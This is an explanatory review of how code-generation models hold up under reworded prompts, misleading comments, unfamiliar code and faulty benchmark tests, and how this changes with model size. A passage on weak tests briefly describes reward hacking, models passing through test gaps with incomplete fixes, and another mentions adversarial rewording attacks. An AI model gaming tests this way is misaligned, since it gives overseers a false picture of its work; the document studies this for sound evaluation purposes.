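# Robustness of code-generation models to altered and unfamiliar programming tasks, and how it changes with scale

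## How code models are tested and what makes a task unfamiliar

Code-generation models are language models that write programs from a description of what the program should do. They complete lines in a programmer's editor and write whole functions on request, and the newest ones repair and extend large software projects over many steps. Researchers grade them by running the programs they write, though a program may pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. A model that does well on a standard set of tasks may still fail when a task is worded differently or involves a programming language the model has rarely seen. Robustness here means how much of a model's success survives these changes, and it is an open question whether larger and more capable models keep more of it.

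### From a description to a graded program

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described the procedure for Codex, an early OpenAI model for Python. The prompt gave the function's name, its arguments and a docstring, a short comment stating what the function should do. Codex continued from there, and the researchers cut the text off where it began something new, such as a second function. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different programs.

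Many different programs can also be correct for the same task, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often overlapped more with the reference solution than correct ones did, and used unit tests instead. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. For a function that adds one to every number in a list, a test might check that the input 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 3, 4. The program counts as correct if it passes every test. This grading is automatic and ignores style, but it misses faults that the tests don't cover.

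The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for a task, researchers draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

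Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from the ten, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83 here, is biased.

A score at a high k (many samples per problem) is realistic only if someone has tests to identify a correct program. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A user who wants one working program and has no tests can expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

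### The standard benchmarks, and coding agents

Codex earned those scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems are handwritten because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already held solutions to many public exercises. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks with three tests each. These are visible tests, meaning that the prompt includes the same tests the grader runs. Early models improved steadily with size on both benchmarks. On MBPP, success rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, from 244 million to 137 billion parameters.

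*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests, records the date of each, and grades solutions with tests the model never sees. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. It uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, which average 438,000 lines of code. A fix must make previously failing tests pass without breaking the project's other tests. The best model at launch, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

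Claude 2 received a selection of files and wrote one patch, whereas current systems mostly work as coding agents, in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, checking each result before the next step. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools these agents use, including text search, code editors, debuggers and a terminal. The software that supplies the tools and manages the steps is called the scaffold, or in some papers the harness. When two models are tested in different scaffolds, the difference between their results partly reflects the scaffolds.

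Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, avoided that problem by running seven current models on one platform. Practising engineers wrote the 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The graders award partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the three weakest models scored between 32% and 34%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks were chosen because they are hard for current models, so the scores don't show how often the models would succeed at everyday work.

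### Three ways a task can change

A task might ask for a function that adds one to every number in a list. A tester can reword the request as "increase each entry by one", introduce a spelling mistake or rename the function. These changes are called meaning-preserving perturbations because the same programs remain correct, and a competent programmer would hardly notice them. If a model then succeeds less often, this suggests that it depends on the wording. Average scores can hide this dependence, so some researchers count only the tasks that a model solves under every version.

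The request can instead be worded plainly but involve unfamiliar material, such as a programming language with little public code, a company's private library, or a public library whose functions have changed since the model was trained. A model may fail these tasks only because it lacks a fact that nobody could guess. Such tests are informative when the prompt supplies the missing documentation or the model could find it.

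A task's tests can also depart from its description, and they sometimes reject correct solutions as a result. In one SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI examined, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for such hidden requirements in SWE-Milestone, a coding-agent benchmark, and found that 25 of 98 graded tasks had tests that depended on an unstated and unguessable name or path. The affected parts failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable parts without the defect. Removing the faulty tests left the ranking of the models largely unchanged but shifted scores within individual projects.

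Tests can also accept bad work. If the only checks on the add-one function were the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (5, 3, 5), a program that stored those two answers would pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes through as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. When a model gets its score through such a gap, researchers call it reward hacking. The gap is easy to see in code because the program can be run and inspected, whereas an image classifier only outputs a label from a fixed list, and a wrong label reveals little about what the classifier was tracking.

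Faulty grading also distorts measurements of the other two changes. OpenAI had experts review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Because the sample was selected this way, the rate does not carry over to the full set of 500 tasks, but at least 82 of the 500, about one in six, were defective. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

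### Secret training data and contamination

An out-of-distribution task is one unlike those in the model's training data. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because developers rarely publish the data for them to search. A codebase labeled "unfamiliar" may therefore be familiar to the model. The projects in Pigott's benchmark, for example, are open source, so the training data may include much of their code even if the requested change is new.

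Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, also makes it hard to tell whether a task is unfamiliar to a model. Gu and colleagues point out that contamination is hard to detect in code because the same solution can be written in ways that look quite different. One way around this is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did markedly worse on contest problems published after its cutoff, and that a DeepSeek model's performance dropped sharply on problems published after August 2023. They also found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on the newer contest problems.

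OpenAI later found more direct evidence of contamination when it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it recalled a parameter from the project's later release history that the tests required but the description did not.

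A task published after a model's training cutoff can still be familiar. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) gave models a program and an input and had them predict the output. This tests code reading, which is easier to control than code writing. The researchers then mutated each program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, so that it still ran but gave a different result. GPT-4o scored 91.2% on contest solutions from before its cutoff and 89.4% on later ones, a small drop that by itself suggests little memorization. On mutated versions of the later programs, it scored 79.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that human-written code repeats common patterns regardless of its date, and that mutation breaks those patterns.

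Their second method was to generate random programs in a small made-up language and translate them into Python, which makes it unlikely that any model had seen them before. Even so, the researchers could only infer from the models' behaviour that these programs were unfamiliar. A model that scores equally well on original and mutated programs may have seen both kinds or may generalize well. To tell which, the researchers showed models both versions and asked them to work on the one they were more confident about. OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfect on both, but it still chose the original version of common list functions 97.4% of the time. With the randomly generated programs, it chose each version almost equally often.

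### The pattern in classifiers

Before code models became common, research on image classifiers had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on shifted data from another source. On rescaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and a second test set that other researchers collected in nearly the same way, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reported a similar pattern for text. Models that did better on the original Wikipedia-based test also did better on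 questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

Larger models therefore looked more robust in the sense that they scored higher on shifted data, but they still scored lower on it than on familiar data. Changing a model's size moved it along the line, which lay below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. Researchers call a rise above the usual line "effective robustness", a measure that *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied to over 350 models.

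Even early results included exceptions to the pattern that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar tissue images ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse this pattern, so that more accurate models on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

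The evidence for language models is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how consistently models answered reworded benchmark questions. Among models of 16 to 150 billion parameters, consistency rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models it fell as accuracy rose (−0.51). A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed two families of language models through fine-tuning and tested them on several datasets that differed from the training data. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found that performance on one of these datasets did not reliably correlate with performance on another. Robustness to rewording may therefore be a poor predictor of robustness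 to a new programming language.

The pattern found in image classifiers is harder to test in code models. Miller and colleagues mostly trained their models on one known dataset, whereas code models are trained on different data that outsiders cannot inspect, so a task that is shifted for one model may be familiar to another.

### Size, capability and two measures of loss

Model size, the number of parameters, is informative mainly within one family, where the training is similar. Developers of the leading commercial models do not usually publish it, so comparisons among those models rely on capability, meaning general performance on standard benchmarks. A more capable model may do better for reasons unrelated to its size. Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ, both from the Qwen series, each have a version with 32 billion parameters, but on mutated list functions Yang and colleagues recorded 73.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder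 and 95.7% for QwQ, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering.

The size of a loss also depends on how it is measured. An absolute drop is the difference in percentage points, and a relative drop is that difference divided by the original score. The table shows both for models released in 2023 and 2024, using Yang and colleagues' results on common list functions before and after mutation.

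| Model | Original | Mutated | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 85.4% | 31.6% | 53.8 points | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.4 points | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 94.1% | 58.7% | 35.4 points | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 97.1% | 70.3% | 26.8 points | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.2 points | 26.3% |

The larger DeepSeek-Coder lost slightly more points than the smaller one but a smaller share of its original success rate, so which model is more robust depends on the measure. In the Qwen family, robustness improves with size on both measures, although almost all of the gain comes between 7 and 14 billion parameters. On contest solutions from before the training cutoff, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 12.4 points when the programs were mutated, while the 14-billion one lost 6.2. The larger model scored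 higher on the original programs, and the two scored almost the same on the mutated ones.

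## How to measure the effect of rewording a task

To measure how much rewording hurts a model's performance, researchers must decide which changes to make and how to combine the results into a score. Both decisions affect whether larger models appear more robust, as the results of an early benchmark, ReCode, show. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) altered the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP in about 30 ways and tested open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use the scores that ReCode introduced. For example, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies one of them to the translation of programs from C to Rust.

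### ReCode's four groups of changes

| Part of the prompt | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Docstring | "Write a function" becomes "Wrihe a function" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
| Code syntax | A `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop |
| Code format | An empty line appears after the last line of code |

The docstring group includes typos, random capitals, stray spaces, changes of tense, synonyms, and paraphrases made by machine-translating the text into German and back. Changes to the function name switch between naming styles or introduce typos and synonyms. The other two groups alter code, so Wang and colleagues put the first half of the reference solution into the prompt and had the model finish it. Syntax changes rewrite this code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or adding "dead code", a block that never runs.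 Format changes affect only its layout.

Supplying half the solution makes a task easier, so each group needs its own baseline. The largest model, CodeGen-mono with 16 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of HumanEval tasks from the description alone and 54.9% with half the solution.

Many of the changes are random. A typo, for example, can fall on any letter. For each random change, Wang and colleagues made five versions of every prompt and counted a task as solved only if the model solved all five. For a task to count as solved across a whole group of changes, the model had to solve every version of every change in the group. The docstring group has seven random changes with five versions each and three fixed changes with one version each, or 38 altered prompts per task. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

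### Three scores

ReCode's first score, Robust Pass, extends pass@k to the worst case. The model writes n programs for each of the s versions of a prompt. Let r be the number of rounds, out of n, in which the model solves all s versions. Then

RPₛ@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)]

With one program per version, this is worst-case success, the share of tasks that the model solves whichever of the tested wordings a user chooses. The score can rise because the model solves more tasks, even if it remains as sensitive to wording as before.

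Robust Drop is the relative drop from plain success to worst-case success:

RDₛ@k = (pass@k − RPₛ@k) / pass@k

This allows a comparison between models that start from different levels, but it is noisy for weak models, which have few successes to lose.

Robust Relative also counts changes in the other direction, since a model sometimes fails the original prompt and solves an altered one. With one program per prompt,

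RRₛ@1 = (L + G) / N

where N is the number of tasks. L counts the tasks that the model solves in the original wording but fails in at least one altered version. G counts the tasks that it fails in the original wording but solves in at least one altered version. For larger samples, Wang and colleagues replace each count with a term of the same form as pass@k.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks as originally worded and still solves 30 of those in every altered version. Of the 50 tasks it originally failed, it solves 10 in at least one altered version but none in every altered version. Robust Pass is then 30/100, or 30%, Robust Drop is 20/50, or 40%, and Robust Relative is (20 + 10)/100, or 30%.

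A model can have a low Robust Relative because it consistently fails. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had the lowest value for HumanEval docstrings, 11%, but it originally solved only 20 of the 164 tasks and solved only 6 under every version. A model that failed every task under every version would score zero, the best possible value. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) proposes measuring the standard deviation of a model's performance across rewrites, which has the same weakness. Both measure stability, so they are informative only alongside a measure of success.

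### What happened as models grew

The table shows ReCode's HumanEval results for the three sizes of CodeGen-mono, a family of models specialized in Python.

| Part altered | Score | 2B | 6B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Plain success | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.305 |
| | Worst-case success | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| | Relative drop | 47% | 60% | 58% |
| Function name | Plain success | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.305 |
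| | Worst-case success | 0.140 | 0.146 | 0.213 |
| | Relative drop | 39% | 44% | 30% |
| Code syntax | Plain success | 0.402 | 0.518 | 0.549 |
| | Worst-case success | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.159 |
| | Relative drop | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| Code format | Plain success | 0.402 | 0.518 | 0.549 |
| | Worst-case success | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.354 |
| | Relative drop | 33% | 47% | 36% |

In the docstring rows, the smallest model solved 38 of the 164 tasks in their original wording and the largest solved 50. Under all 38 altered docstrings, the smallest solved 20 and the largest 21. The relative drop was therefore 47% for the smallest model, (0.232 − 0.122)/0.232, and 58% for the largest, (0.305 − 0.128)/0.305. The largest model was slightly better by worst-case success but clearly worse by relative drop.

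Changes to the function name gave a different result. The number of tasks solved under every version rose from 23 to 35, and the relative drop shrank from 39% to 30%. Whether robustness improves with scale thus depends on the perturbation as well as the metric.

With only 38 and 50 solved tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages is about 10 points, so chance alone could explain either change. On the larger MBPP benchmark, both trends nearly disappear. From the smallest to the largest model, the relative drop rose from 57% to 60% for docstrings and from 30% to 31% for function names.

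ReCode also covers two other model families, InCoder and CodeGen-multi, the latter of which is not specialized in Python. Comparing the smallest and largest model in each of the three families, on two benchmarks and under four groups of changes, gives 24 comparisons. The larger model had higher worst-case success in 22 of them and a smaller relative drop in 16. Larger models of that period were thus fairly consistently better in the worst case, but they did not reliably keep a greater share of their original success.

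Wang and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Robust Relative, which rose on average from about 28% for the smallest CodeGen-mono model to about 36% for the largest. They suggested that larger models may risk overfitting, that is, relying on accidental features of the prompts. But the score also rises when a model starts to solve altered versions of tasks that it fails in the original wording, and this need not be a sign of overfitting.

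IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) reran ReCode on newer families. In the Granite series, average worst-case success rose from 40.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.0% at 34 billion. But the docstring score fell from 28.2% to 25.5% between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models before rising to 36.3% in the largest. IBM's robustness results don't include relative drops, so they don't show whether the larger models lost a smaller share of their success. *TREAT* (2025) tested newer models and found that all of them declined under code perturbations, but reasoning models such as GPT-5 declined less.

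### Average, worst-case and adversarial results

Worst-case scores are low partly because a model must solve every version of a task. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each of 38 versions, it would solve all 38 only 14% of the time. In ReCode, no single docstring change lowered the success rate of the largest CodeGen-mono as much as the whole group did. Putting the docstring into the past tense left the rate unchanged, and translating it into German and back lowered the rate by 20%. Typos lowered it by 38%, though that figure is itself the worst case over five versions.

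*NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead applied each kind of change separately and averaged the success rates, after correcting faulty prompts by hand. One of its six models, InCoder with 6 billion parameters, was also in ReCode. InCoder's success rate on HumanEval fell from 16.1% to an average of 15.2% in *NLPerturbator*, but from 15.2% to 6.7% under ReCode's docstring changes. The two studies made somewhat different changes, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. An average estimates how likely a model is to solve a task when the prompt is reworded, while a worst-case score measures how many tasks it solves under every wording in the test.

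An average can still hide a large effect from one kind of change. When Chen, Li and colleagues turned instructions into questions ("Can you write…"), InCoder's success on MBPP fell from 19.7% to 15.6%, a relative drop of 21%. Another model, WizardCoder, answered one such question with a function whose two return values were swapped, so it reported odd numbers as even.

A worst-case score also depends on the number of versions. As Wang and colleagues raised s from 1 to 10, the relative drop grew but began to level off. They recommended five versions as a compromise between computation and coverage. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same changes and number of versions.

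Even the worst of many random versions is milder than an adversarial test, in which the tester uses the model's responses or internal calculations to search for a wording that makes it fail. Wang and colleagues left such attacks out of ReCode because they are resource-intensive and it is hard to keep their wording natural. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-2 that used the model's internals to choose its changes and altered an average of 1.8 words per prompt. Such results matter for security, where someone is trying to make the model fail, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary users will encounter failures caused by wording.

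### Whether the changes preserve the task

All these scores assume that the altered prompt still describes the same program. Wang and colleagues checked this by showing original and altered prompts to five people who knew Python. On a scale from 0 (meaning totally changed) to 1 (meaning exactly preserved), the average rating was 0.92. In 90% of the pairs, a majority of raters judged the meaning exactly preserved. Altered prompts scored lower than the originals for naturalness (0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, compared with 0.92), mainly because of the typos. The raters agreed only moderately about meaning and less about naturalness.

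A 90% rate may be good enough for an average score, but a worst-case score needs a much higher one. If 2% of altered prompts were impossible to solve and were spread randomly across tasks, 54% of tasks would have at least one among their 38 versions. Every model would then fail those tasks, however robust it was. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks and kinds of change, so fewer tasks would be affected.

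Typos are the easier case because a reader can usually recover the intended word. ReCode altered each letter with a probability of only 5% and left unchanged the names of functions, variables and data types that appear in the code. Some results are still hard to read, such as a prompt in which "smaller" became "wnaller" and "decomposed" became "decimposev". Random capitals look odd but leave every word recognizable, and most raters considered them possible but rare in practice.

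Synonyms are riskier because a wrong one can change the request. In one of ReCode's examples, a task about finding words in a string became a task about finding them in a "chain", which is a synonym for "string" in everyday English but not in programming. Chen, Li and colleagues had the same problem when their software replaced "odd" with "queer" in a task about odd numbers. Of the 52 practitioners they surveyed, 96% considered synonym substitution realistic, more than for any other change. But when two of the researchers inspected the automatic substitutions, they found only 21.3% natural on HumanEval and 41.2% on MBPP. Practitioners judged 18 of the 25 proposed kinds of change realistic. The seven they rejected included inserting a synonym beside the original word, as in "find discover", a change that ReCode includes.

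Poor synonyms may therefore account for some of the apparent sensitivity to single words. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that the smallest CodeGen-mono model lost 24% of its success under word-level changes, 12% under character-level changes and 5% under sentence-level changes. Without a check on the substitutions, it is unclear how much of the 24% reflects a weakness of the model.

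Consistently changing the names in a program preserves its meaning, but can remove information that a human reader would also use. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model summarized a program's purpose when its names were intact, but only described the code line by line after the researchers replaced them. In ReCode, renaming a variable to a plausible alternative reduced the number of HumanEval tasks that the largest CodeGen-mono solved from 90 to 85, and renaming it to the uninformative `VAR_0` reduced the number to 81. The difference between the two renamings is small, but it is in the expected direction, since `VAR_0` removes more information.

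Changes to code can also alter its behaviour by mistake. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 39 published code changes that were supposed to preserve behaviour, inspected the results on C and C++ functions, and found that 23 changed what the code did. Three of ReCode's syntax changes come from NatGen, one of the four toolkits they checked. ReCode applies them to Python, so the error rate doesn't carry over directly, but the finding shows that changes published as "semantic-preserving" don't always preserve behaviour.

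Dead code needs particular scrutiny because it dominates ReCode's syntax results. For the largest CodeGen-mono on HumanEval, dead code alone produced the syntax group's entire relative drop of 71%, while no other syntax change caused a drop of more than 15%. In one failed task, the inserted block was a loop that never runs, with a `return` statement inside it, right where the model had to continue. The model added only an empty line, as if the function were finished. Another example in the paper has a `break` statement under `if False`, before any loop begins. A `break` outside a loop is a syntax error in current versions of Python even if it can never run, so no continuation could make that function work. ReCode's conclusion that models are most sensitive to syntax is therefore mainly a finding about dead code, and some of the failures may come from the inserted code itself.

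A change that preserves a program's behaviour may still be one that few programmers would make. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), professional developers judged 58.8% of such changes natural, and their agreement with one another was only fair.

### Finding the smallest change that causes failure

ReCode counts how often a model fails on a set of changes fixed in advance, whereas Paul, Zhu and Bayley look for the smallest rewording that makes a model fail. Their software replaces words in a task description with words that appear in similar contexts in a large body of text. It creates an average of 236 paraphrases per task and gives them to the model in order of their distance from the original, nearest first. It stops at the first failure, so it needs only about 15 queries per task.

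The method yields two distances for each original description t. Writing d(x, t) for the distance between a paraphrase x and t, they are

minimal distance to failure = the smallest d(x, t) at which the model fails

maximal safe distance = the largest d(x, t) at which the model succeeds on x and on every paraphrase closer to t

Suppose a task's paraphrases lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 5 from the original wording, and the model succeeds at 1 and 2 but fails at 4. The maximal safe distance is 2 and the minimal distance to failure is 4. These values can differ because only a limited number of sentences lie close to any given sentence. They coincide for images, where a tester can change a pixel by an arbitrarily small amount. The model's overall score consists of the average of each value across all tasks.

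Paul and colleagues tested the method on 900 Java tasks. The models typically failed after two or three words were replaced with about their second or third closest alternatives. They failed sooner on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading.

The paraphrases often change a task's meaning, even when they alter only two or three words. In a task about replacing a character in a text, for example, "character" may become "protagonist" and "write" may become "publish". Paul and colleagues deliberately kept such misused words, reasoning that users also make mistakes. However, a human programmer might also misunderstand a garbled request, so a model's failure on one does not necessarily show a weakness.

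Their formal definition of failure is also unusual because it compares the model's program for the paraphrase with its program for the original description, using automatically generated tests. The distances therefore measure consistency rather than correctness, so a model that corrected its mistake after a rewording would count as failing.

The ranking of models depends partly on how the researchers measure distance. They tried ten measures, from counts of edited words to a language model's rating of similarity in meaning. Only the language model's rating showed Gemini Pro as significantly more robust than all three other models. The method dates from November 2026, but the models are much older: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Falcon with 7 billion. They come from four developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

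## How recent models respond to reworded prompts and misleading code

Studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat such tests on newer models, though not all of them require the models to write programs. In the two studies that compare the most models, the models only predict a program's output, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, but the code also contains false comments and irrelevant lines. How well a model predicts output is only indirect evidence of how well it writes programs.

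### Predicting the output of misleading code

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, most of them released in 2024, on 1,279 prediction questions. Of these, 800 use short synthetic programs and 479 use solutions people had submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The researchers altered the code without changing its result, and ran every altered program to check that it still worked.

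For the structural alterations, the researchers replaced names with meaningless ones, rewrote conditions in a roundabout form, or inserted code that has no effect. Other alterations added false statements in plain English, as comments or as messages that the program prints. The most targeted ones were plausible but wrong hints about what the program does. For example, a hint might state that a function returns a list unchanged when it actually adds one to every number.

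When the models had to answer without reasoning first, rewritten conditions lowered their scores by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. Inserted code lowered scores by 6.5 points, and all the structural changes together lowered them by 14.0. False comments lowered scores by 13.5 points, printed messages by 13.3 and hints by 11.1. Renaming lowered scores by 8.2 points on the LeetCode programs but only 2.4 on the synthetic ones, whose functions already had the uninformative name `f`.

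The losses that false comments cause in prediction tasks don't carry over directly to code generation. The right answer in a prediction task depends only on the code, so a model that follows a false comment is wrong. But when a model is asked to write code, a comment that contradicts the rest of the prompt might be a real instruction, and there may be no single correct program.

The table shows results for the model families that Lam and colleagues tested in more than one size or version. The relative drop is a weighted average in which the combined structural changes count for half, hints for a quarter, and comments and printed messages for an eighth each.

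| Model | Success on original code, answering at once | Relative drop, answering at once | Relative drop, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.6% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | 30.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
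| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 23.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 28.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 18.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.7% | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 19.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% | 21.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 30.9% | 7.0% |

In most families, the larger model's success rate fell by a smaller proportion. Llama 3.3 also declined less than the older Llama 3.1 of the same size. Gemini was the exception when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, since 1.5 Pro declined more than 1.5 Flash, and the newer 2.0 Flash declined the most. With step-by-step reasoning, the order reversed, and 2.0 Flash declined the least.

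The trend is weaker than the weighted average suggests. Measured in percentage points, the smallest Llama 3.1 model lost about 8.1 and the largest about 9.1. Individual alterations can also go against the trend. When the models answered immediately, wrong hints reduced Qwen2.5's success rate, in relative terms, by 14.3% at 14 billion parameters, 19.7% at 32 billion and 24.7% at 72 billion.

Lam and colleagues also gave models the output of the synthetic programs and asked for an input that would produce it. Combined structural changes again lowered success, by 26.6% on average, and wrong hints lowered it by 20.0%, but false comments raised it by 4.2%. Several inputs can produce the same output, and the comments happened to suggest shortcuts to one of them, so a model could score higher without following the code.

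### Models trained to reason

*TREAT* applied the same kinds of alteration to programs from two other exercise sites and tested 16 models, again on output prediction. The seven models that reasoned at length before answering had an average relative drop of 4.6%, compared with 21.5% for the nine that answered immediately. GPT-5, which solved 99.5% of the original questions, had no average drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 1.0%, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which answered immediately, dropped by 22.9% and 28.3%.

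The two groups contain different models, so training and general capability may account for part of the gap. Their results also overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 6.7% without reasoning, whereas Qwen3-235B lost 12.3% with it, mostly because of false comments. The smaller Qwen3-32B lost 4.0%. But Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The strongest models got nearly every question right, so harder programs might still reveal a weakness.

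Longer reasoning does not always protect a model from a wrong hint. Lam and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort on the LeetCode programs. Hints lowered its success rate by 19.6 points at low effort and by 28.4 points at high effort, where it had answered every original question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less on the same questions, though both wrote more than twice as much reasoning as they did without hints. QwQ produced over 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 questions. In one case it computed the right output, then rechecked it repeatedly because of the hint and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

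### A near-collapse on HumanEval

The largest reported loss in program writing comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open models on altered HumanEval prompts. After word-level changes, the share of tasks solved fell from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen-32B and from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, relative drops of 98% and 96%. Adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered success much less, to 30.7% and 36.8% respectively.

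The word-level changes include typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Romanou and colleagues attribute the collapse to models copying these errors into their code. When the prompt contained split words, a model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but isn't valid Python. The same group of changes lowered scores far less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen-32B fell from 65.1% to 50.2% and Llama only from 53.8% to 50.5%. Damaged words therefore seem especially harmful when they end up in code that must run.

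Copying a damaged name is a weakness if the model was free to correct it. A programmer who read "numbe r" in a description would write `number`. But the function's name and arguments in a HumanEval prompt are already part of the program. If the software splits one of them and the grader runs the altered prompt together with the model's continuation, the program is broken before the model writes anything, and the failure is due to the perturbation.

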